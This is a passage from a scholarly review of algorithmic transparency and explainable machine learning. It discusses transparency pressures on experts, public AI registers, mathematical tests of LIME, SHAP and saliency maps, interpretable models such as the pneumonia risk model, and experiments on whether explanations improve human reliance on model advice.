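2. Non-experts cannot assess many of the experts' real reasons.
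3. So experts come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can assess.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends most on step 2. Some expert reasons are explicit but hard to follow, such as a statistician's objection to a method. Others are hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it is ill. If she could act only on reasons she could spell out for a layperson, she would have to work like a beginner.

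The distortion can go further than O'Neill feared. Members of Congress once accused the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American artists, of misusing money because plays it had supported did badly at the box office. An agency under this pressure could keep choosing plays for their quality and invent other reasons for the public. But anyone can check ticket sales, so it might have to rule out plays that would sell badly and choose the best of the rest. Eventually its staff might come to believe that a good play is one that sells. Nguyen considers this the most serious effect, because the experts have then stopped using their expertise.

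A badly chosen measure can make success look like failure. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its rating would fall.

Nguyen's evidence mostly concerns simple measures that outsiders use to judge experts. He chose these cases because he thinks they show transparency at its most intrusive, and they are weaker evidence about publishing code or records. A loan scorer's weights stay the same whoever reads them, but the people who build the scorer may behave differently. If the bank had to publish the scorer's features, they might drop one that would look bad in a newspaper, even though it predicts repayment well. Whether that would be a loss depends on why the feature looked bad.

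Nguyen himself defends transparency for COMPAS, the model that predicts rearrest. Its developers had to decide, for example, whether to use data on defendants' social and economic position, which improves the predictions but can lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Machine learning experts are not experts in fairness, so they have no special claim to make that choice unobserved. The same reasoning applies to a bank's data scientists when they decide how many good customers the bank may wrongly refuse.

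Nguyen's argument is therefore in tension with Kemper and Kolkman's. Accountability needs critics, but critics who lack the relevant knowledge can push experts towards worse work. Expert regulators would reduce this problem, but the public would then have to trust the regulators, some of whom hope for jobs in the industry they regulate.

Nguyen finds some hope in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's suggestion that people can extend their trust from fields they can judge to fields they cannot. Anyone can see that a bridge stays up, so people can trust its engineers, then the materials scientists the engineers rely on, and so on to theoretical physicists. A bank's losses on bad loans could provide a similar starting point for trusting its predictions, but there is no equally clear test of fairness.

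### Whether looking across can replace disclosure

Ananny and Crawford write that looking inside a system is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient" for accountability. Their ten limits each describe a way disclosure can fail, so they support only the claim that it is insufficient. Bovens's definition of accountability already implies that disclosure alone can never be enough.

To show that looking inside is sometimes unnecessary, Ananny and Crawford would need a case in which people held someone to account without doing it. Such cases are easy to imagine if "inside" means inside the model. For example, an ombudsman could find against the bank because its complaints office ignored an applicant's proof that she had paid on time. But the ombudsman would need the applicant's file and the office's correspondence, which somebody would have to disclose. If transparency covers an institution's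 records as well as its code, it is much harder to defend the claim that transparency is sometimes unnecessary.

Ananny and Crawford's theory of truth does not justify the stronger claim. They reject the correspondence theory in favour of pragmatism, which they describe as treating truths as "meanings achieved through relations, not revelations". From this they infer that nobody can learn what a system really is by looking inside one part of it. Someone who accepts the correspondence theory can reach the same practical conclusion more simply. The bank's officers overrule 40 in 100 refusals for one group and 10 in 100 for another, and because this is a fact about the officers, nobody will find it in the formula.

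Pragmatism may even weaken an applicant's position. When she says that the bank recorded two late payments but she made only one, she means that its record does not match what happened. If truth were whatever emerged once the parties settled their dispute, the side with more lawyers would have an advantage in determining what was true. A pragmatist could reply that her bank statements should settle the dispute, but someone who holds the correspondence theory would check them too.

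de Troya and colleagues came close to testing directly whether people can look across a system with little disclosure. They studied a Dutch city that uses a program called Avola to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written to represent the law, so nobody has to decipher trained weights. Eight people took part, from the city government, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations. After interviews and a first workshop, six of them received a draft map of the system, based mainly on its entry in the city's public register, and marked what was missing or unclear.

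Using the maps, the researchers identified hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone. The register stressed that caseworkers make the final decision, but a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that it could not show the conditions in which they decide. For example, a caseworker who is short of time and has to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing might accept a wrong recommendation based on out-of-date records. If staff handled each complaint separately, the same error could recur without anyone noticing.

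Looking across therefore revealed more than the published entry did. But the researchers also relied on interviews with city staff and on an unpublished assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. The register recorded only that the city had carried out this assessment. The document showed that the city did not track error rates, because it considered errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. City staff let the team read the document, which other outsiders could obtain through a freedom of information request. The researchers inferred the hazards as possibilities and found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

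The ombudsman's staff added least to the maps. One said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen care more about how a decision affects a citizen than about how the system works. A map of institutions, like a list of weights, can leave out the person the decision affects. De Troya and colleagues nevertheless ask outsiders not to dismiss registers as disingenuous, since public bodies often lack the staff and money to do better.

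Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, has similar gaps on a larger scale. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries. They found plenty of information on what the tools do and how they save time, but little on how staff learn to use them, when staff may overrule them or what happens when they fail. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system uses. Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability".

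Their study covers only what the register contains, so it cannot show how officials use the systems in practice. But the government could publish much of what they found missing, including the training that staff receive, the number of recommendations staff overrule and the known error rate. In the invented loan case, the unequal treatment of newcomers would appear if the bank released its record of overruled refusals by type of customer. An auditor would have to know to ask for that record, and she would learn to do so by looking across the bank. But looking across would not get her the record if the bank refused to hand it over.

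## Mathematical and computational tests of explanation methods

Suppose the bank replaces its three-weight formula with a neural network. Even if it publishes every weight, a refused applicant will need a separate program to work out what mattered in her case. Researchers have used mathematics and experiments on models to test whether the explanations these programs produce describe the model. These tests involve no human participants, so they don't measure how people respond to the explanations.

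### Fitting a simple model near one case

LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, does systematically what Burrell did by hand when she deleted words from an email and ran the filter again. To explain why a model blocked one email, the program works like this:

1. It makes many copies of the email, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
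3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the recorded outputs, using no more than a fixed number of words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

In symbols, for a model f and an email x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the copies z. The closeness weight π(z) makes errors on similar copies count for more, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out sums with more than ten words.

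If "transfer" gets a coefficient of 0.2, the fitted sum adds 0.2 to the probability of spam when that word is present, but only for emails much like this one. The coefficient describes the fitted sum, which may match the model badly even for those emails. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly nonlinear around the case in question, there may be no faithful weighted sum to find. The parts used in the explanation can also be the wrong ones. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of important patches will not reveal that. A user can still measure how well the sum fits the copies.

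LIME can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model correctly classified 94% of the messages kept out of training, but LIME's explanation for one message showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Even a reader without expertise can see that this pattern won't hold outside this dataset.

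### Dividing up a score

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features and called the method SHAP. The "winnings" are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. Feature i gets the share

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

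where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The quantity v(S) is the average output when the features in S have this person's values and the others vary as they do among other people. The fraction of factorials makes φᵢ an average over all the orders in which one could reveal her features.

Suppose a model with two interacting features deducts 30 points from anyone who has both a large debt and a late payment, and nothing from anyone else. Half of all applicants have a large debt and half have a late payment, independently of each other. The applicant being scored has both.

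| What we know about her | Average deduction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 |
| Large debt | 15 |
| Late payment | 15 |
| Both | 30 |

The expected deduction rises by 7.5 points if we reveal the debt first and by 15 if we reveal it after the late payment. Debt's share is the average of the two, 11.25 points, and the late payment gets the same. The two shares add up to 22.5 points, the difference between her deduction and the average deduction.

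If she paid off the debt, she would gain all 30 points, not the 11.25 that SHAP attributes to it. For another applicant with a large debt but no late payment, paying off the debt would not change her score, yet SHAP still attributes a loss of (7.5 + 0)/2 = 3.75 points to it. The shares also depend on the other applicants. If only one in ten had a late payment, the first applicant's shares would become 8.25 for debt and 20.25 for the late payment, even though the model and her file were the same.

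Lundberg and Lee recommend SHAP because of three properties. The features' shares and the average output add up to the model's output, and a missing feature gets no share. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with all three properties. If we want these properties, that settles how to divide the score, but an applicant who wants to know what to change may need a different kind of explanation.

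If the features are independent, the formula for a weighted sum makes each feature's share its weight times the difference between her value and the average. If the average applicant earned £35,000, owed £5,000 and had never paid late, the shares for the original loan scorer would again be 10, 9 and 20 points. The calculation is slow for complex models because 20 features form over a million sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample. One such program, Kernel SHAP, follows LIME's procedure with closeness weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

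### Scrambling the network

Explanations of image models are often *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels a method scores as important. The simplest kind shows the *gradient*, or how much a slight change to each individual pixel would change the output.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared the maps with those from properly trained networks.

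When the team randomised the weights in the network's layers, the gradient maps changed, as did the maps from GradCAM, a method based on the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation resembles the gradient method but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised, so they cannot help anyone find a fault in the weights.

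Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against "bird", lost all relation to those in the original map almost immediately, and a person looking at the maps could easily have missed this.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines using neither a model nor training data. Its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggest that such maps are persuasive because gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges, which catch people's attention. The maps would then look sensible whether or not they reflect the model.

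One weakness of the test is that its results depend on the images and the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A method may fail on simpler images because a single digit on a black background leaves it little else to highlight, even in a scrambled network.

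Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that drew random dots, and moved them whenever a weight changed, would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image model designed to be interpretable, finds that its maps change greatly under randomisation, and treats this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result is evidence that the maps depend on the model's weights, but it is not enough to establish that they show what the model sees.

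### Different answers about the same prediction

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on one prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

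The team turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method lists debt, late payments and income as the top three features, and another lists late payments, postcode and income. The lists share two of their three features, so their *feature agreement* is 2/3. Only income has the same position in both, so their *rank agreement* is 1/3.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation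 of 0.90, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001. When the team asked practitioners how they would settle such disagreements, 86% of the answers amounted to either "don't know" or an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For the original loan scorer, a gradient method reports the weights, +2, −3 and −10, and so ranks debt above income, while SHAP, with the averages given earlier, ranks income above debt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of the reported disagreement is of this kind, because the methods compute different quantities and should not be expected to match. It recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and compare the case with the same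 baseline. If one method gives different rankings on different runs with the same settings, the method itself is unstable.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to features that depend on each other or interact, and searches for groups of cases in which the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. That would spare data scientists some confusion, but agreement produced by training is not evidence that the explanations are correct. Methods can share a mistake even without such training, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in a study of flood detection from radar images.

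### Questions that attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of methods and models, an applicant who uses income's share of her score to infer whether earning more would help may do no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

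The theorem also makes two assumptions about the data and the model:

- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and some of the baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood she is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in either of the ways she wants to tell apart near her case, and follow joined straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition, but weighted sums do not.

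Let a be the chance of correctly concluding that more income helps, and b the chance of correctly concluding that it hurts, each for the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem states that anyone who relies only on the attribution has

a + b ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves this, with a = b = ½.

An invented example shows how the proof works. Two models use only income, and both give an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 16. Near that income, each extra £1,000 raises the score by two points in model A and lowers it by two in model B. We adjust each model's scores for incomes far from £30,000 until its average score over all applicants is 10. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its share to be 16 − 10 = 6 in both models. The applicant sees +6 and cannot tell whether a pay rise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any two local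 behaviours and any share.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so networks trained on real data might still behave well enough for attributions to be informative. To check, the team trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by changing one feature at a time and running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, although few people would ask about the effect of a single pixel.

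Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model on inputs chosen to answer a specific question, which requires someone to know what to ask. The bank could enter the applicant's details with an income of £31,000, then £32,000, and see what happens to the score, much as one would to find a counterfactual explanation. Harder questions take many runs. To test whether small changes in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, affect the output, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. This estimate assumes that the output cannot jump too sharply.

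Data scientists also use SHAP to decide which features to drop from a model. They average the sizes of a feature's shares over many cases and drop the feature if the average is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed models in which a feature's share is zero in every case that could occur, although the output clearly depends on that feature. To compute the shares, SHAP combines values from different people, so it may run the model on an applicant with an income of £12,000 and a mortgage of £900,000. The model's behaviour on such impossible applicants can cancel out its behaviour on real ones.

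They also proved that a simple fix works. If the data scientist first shuffles each column of the data separately, the average also includes the odd combinations, so a small average share means that the feature has little effect.

Someone who controls a model can make its explanations look harmless, so an explanation from someone with a stake in the model is weak evidence unless others can test it.

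### Reasons that change when the model does

When a bank retrains a model, the new version can be as accurate as the old one but rely on different features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that in this situation no ranking of features can at once be faithful to each model, stable from one training run to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. They checked the proof with the theorem-proving software Lean.

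The proof is short. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely related that the model from one training run relies more on income and the model from another relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking would keep the same order for both. So a ranking can't be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the two features tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

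One proposal is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie where the data cannot separate two features. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know what generally predicts loan default, but less useful to an applicant who was refused by one particular model. If that model relied mostly on income, an average over 25 others would misdescribe it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives credit to groups of related features instead of to each feature.

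The type of model can affect the explanation, as can the training run. Thackshanaramana B (2026) compared SHAP explanations from models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets, in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*. In 35.4% of comparisons, the feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings were mostly similar for models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both types rated a defendant high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for one and age for the other.

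Even if each explanation is faithful to its own model, the defendant's "main reason" would still depend on which of the two types of model the developer chose, perhaps for convenience and without ever having to justify the choice.

### Using a readable model from the start

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends giving up post-hoc explanations and training an inherently interpretable model. Her argument relies on the same fact that makes explanations unstable, that many different models can be almost equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. As Rudin and colleagues develop it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

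1. For many problems, a large set of different models comes close to the lowest achievable error.
2. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a model simple enough to read.
3. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent it.
4. Developers should therefore look for a readable model before they settle for an opaque one.

Step 2 makes a readable model likely but does not guarantee one, and developers may have to search to find out whether one exists. The search can be hard, because finding the best small model often takes more computation than fitting a large one. COMPAS suggests that the search can still be worthwhile, since Rudin and colleagues report that COMPAS, despite its many inputs, seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a few.

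The Rashomon effect also limits the usefulness of readable models. Several equally accurate readable models may reject an applicant for different reasons, and nothing in the data makes one of those reasons the right one. But the applicant would at least know why the bank's model rejected her, and could ask why the bank chose that model.

### The rule about asthma

The strongest evidence for Rudin's position is the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, and on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who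 died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers risk. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received especially good care, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which anyone could find and change the weight on asthma.

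In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a model of the form

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can read, such as one showing how risk rises with age. The last sum adds terms for ten pairs of features whose effects depend on each other, which a doctor can view as coloured grids. The model found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they had received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate revealed a quirk in the records. Hospital staff had entered zero for 91% of patients, apparently because their heart rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

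A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. She cannot work out from the data how much to raise it, because the hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The repair would not improve the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model scores well on test data partly because it predicts these patterns. He considers it a good model for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under the usual care, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to guide treatment.

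This is a serious problem for the view that a good test record is enough. The neural network had the best record, but the test data contained the same treatment patterns. Someone could have exposed the network's asthma rule by switching that feature on and off, as Bilodeau and colleagues would recommend, but they would first have had to think of asthma, and the researchers got that idea from the readable rules.

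AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk on the same work, reports that those rules contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease, although the speaker believed the neural network had learned misleading patterns about both. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find the faults in another, which supports Rudin's advice to use the readable model itself. This is only one case, and the researchers stopped before any patient was at risk, so nobody measured how much harm the network would have done.

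### What readability costs

Caruana and colleagues compared the readable model with several others on the pneumonia data and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. On the pneumonia data, the readable model was no less accurate than the others. The table gives the AUC for each model.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
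| Readable curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees trained in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readmission data had thousands of features, so hardly anyone could read the whole model, but a doctor could still see which terms mattered most for one patient.

Results like these are common for tabular data, where each feature, such as age or income, means something by itself. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most methods perform similarly on such data, and that even logistic regression is often hard to beat. The 0.09 difference between the network and logistic regression in the 1990s shows that there are exceptions, at least when the readable model is simple. A hospital or bank can check whether its own data are an exception by training both kinds of model on them.

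Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose measuring the cost directly, by finding the most accurate model at each level of complexity. In their toy example, a model predicts a child's age from height and weight, with both measured on a standard scale:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

Its average squared error is 0.25. Their figures imply that the best model using height alone would have an error of about 0.42, so dropping body weight increases the error. The smaller model may still be preferable, because in the larger one a higher body weight lowers the predicted age, although heavier children are generally older. As with the spam filter, the weight a model gives to one of several related features is easy to misread.

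In images, sound and text, a single pixel or word means little by itself, and a short formula over thousands of them would be neither accurate nor informative. Neural networks do better, and Rudin and colleagues argue that developers can build them with readable parts without losing accuracy, such as networks that classify a picture by comparing it with stored examples. A doctor using such a network could see which examples it used, but the similarity calculation would still be hard to follow. For open-ended language work, such as answering questions or writing software, no fully readable model competes with large neural networks. To understand those systems, people have to study the opaque model itself or rely on the explanations it writes for its own output.

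## Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on models correctly

A loan officer could understand every weight in the bank's formula and still approve the same bad loans. To test whether explanations improve decisions, experimenters give people a task and a model's advice, show some of them an explanation as well, and compare the results.

### What the experiments measure

Many experimenters ask participants how much they trust a model, or count how often participants agree with it. Neither measure shows whether participants followed the model at the right times, which experimenters can judge only if they know which advice was correct. They can then count *over-reliance* (following wrong advice) separately from *under-reliance* (rejecting correct advice). They can also measure *joint accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct.

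In a hypothetical experiment, one group of loan officers decides 100 old loan files with advice from a model that is correct on 80 of them. A second group gets the same advice with explanations.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated trust (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Followed the model when it was right | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
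| Agreed with the model | 72 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| **Correct decisions** | **76 of 100** | **76 of 100** |

The officers who saw explanations trusted the model more and agreed with it more often, but they accepted four more pieces of good advice and four more of bad, so their decisions were no better. Accuracy can also rise without officers getting better at telling good advice from bad. If the explanations had led them to follow the model every time, they would have got 80 files right, but they would have caught none of its mistakes and the bank would not have needed them.

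An experiment can detect over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct. Testing the invented model only on the 80 files where it was right would make its explanations look successful too.

An officer who agrees with the model might have made the same decision without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them had people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The experimenter can then look only at cases where the advice could have made a difference, and count how often an officer changes her decision when she was first wrong and the model was right, and how often she keeps it when she was first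 right and the model was wrong. Someone who relies on a model well does both most of the time.

Explanations seem to have only a small effect on trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.194 squared). Trust is warranted only if people trust good models more than bad ones, and the correlation does not measure whether they did.

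### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model, which was a weighted sum like the loan scorer. The team randomly varied whether the model used two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, or only its predictions.

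All participants could see all eight facts about each apartment, and for ordinary apartments the two models gave identical predictions after rounding. Because everything else stayed the same, any difference in behaviour had to come from how the team presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, a participant guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave her own estimate of the price. The team calculated

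simulation error = |model's prediction − her guess at it|

deviation = |model's prediction − her own estimate|

If she guessed that the model would predict $1.0 million, it actually predicted $1.2 million, and her final estimate was $1.1 million, then her simulation error was $200,000 and her deviation was $100,000.

As the team expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. The team also expected them to follow it more closely than others followed the hidden eight-feature model, which would have improved their estimates, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it. But the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly in how far they were from the model's predictions. Participants did report slightly more confidence in the simple visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

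The team invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction, which was far too high. In the most surprising result, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model estimated the price more accurately than people with one, and among those with a model, the ones who saw the weights did worse.

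The team repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's estimates, following them and pricing ordinary apartments.

### Why visible weights hid the mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew that they would get any help. They then saw the model and could revise their estimates. The team measured how far people moved towards the model, using

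weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guessed $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and revised their guess to $1.0 million had a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the prediction. People gave about the same weight to the simple visible model as to the complex hidden one. They also gave the same weight to the hidden model when the team labelled it a "human expert".

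This time, though, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's predictions for the unusual apartments. One plausible reason is that they had already looked at each apartment without the model, so they may have noticed the odd number of bathrooms. Another may be that the earlier results came from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, people had just written down their guess at the model's prediction, and those who could see the weights had correctly guessed that it would be high.

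The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations. The team recruited another 800 people and dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. People who saw the weights were still worse at correcting the model's predictions for unusual apartments, so anchoring on their own guesses could not be the whole explanation. Other participants saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

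Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. The result fits this explanation well, though the experiment did not measure what people were looking at. They suggest hiding a model's weights until a user asks for them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases, which can help only if that model recognises what is unusual.

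The researchers had found this weakness by reading the weights, which showed that the model overvalued extra bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. They then invented an apartment to exploit it. Seeing inside the model therefore helped people studying its overall behavior but hindered people using it to judge individual cases. So a bank might give the weights to its auditors but not show them to its loan officers.

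### When people and the model are about equally good

Earlier experiments had often found that explanations improved people's accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% with a model and its explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow such a model more often would have raised their accuracy.

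Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model had similar accuracy, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants earned a bonus for high scores, and in the review tasks nobody could earn it just by copying the model. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

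People working with the model were more accurate than either the model or people alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people without help. When they also saw highlights chosen by LIME, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

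Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people did about 5% better with an explanation of its answer than with its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may have learned to be wary of it. If so, explanations are least likely to mislead people on tasks they can already do well without a model.

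The researchers also highlighted evidence for both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have suspected that the model was wrong without knowing the right answer.

The LSAT explanations came from a preparation book, and the researchers wrote supporting arguments for the wrong answers that lacked them. Those results show how people respond to a good argument for a model's answer, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning might have affected them differently. The beer reviews are better evidence on this point because LIME's highlights depended on the model, and the pattern was the same.

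A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference.

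### Clinicians and a biased model

Expertise might protect people from a bad explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. Half the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

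Without the model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
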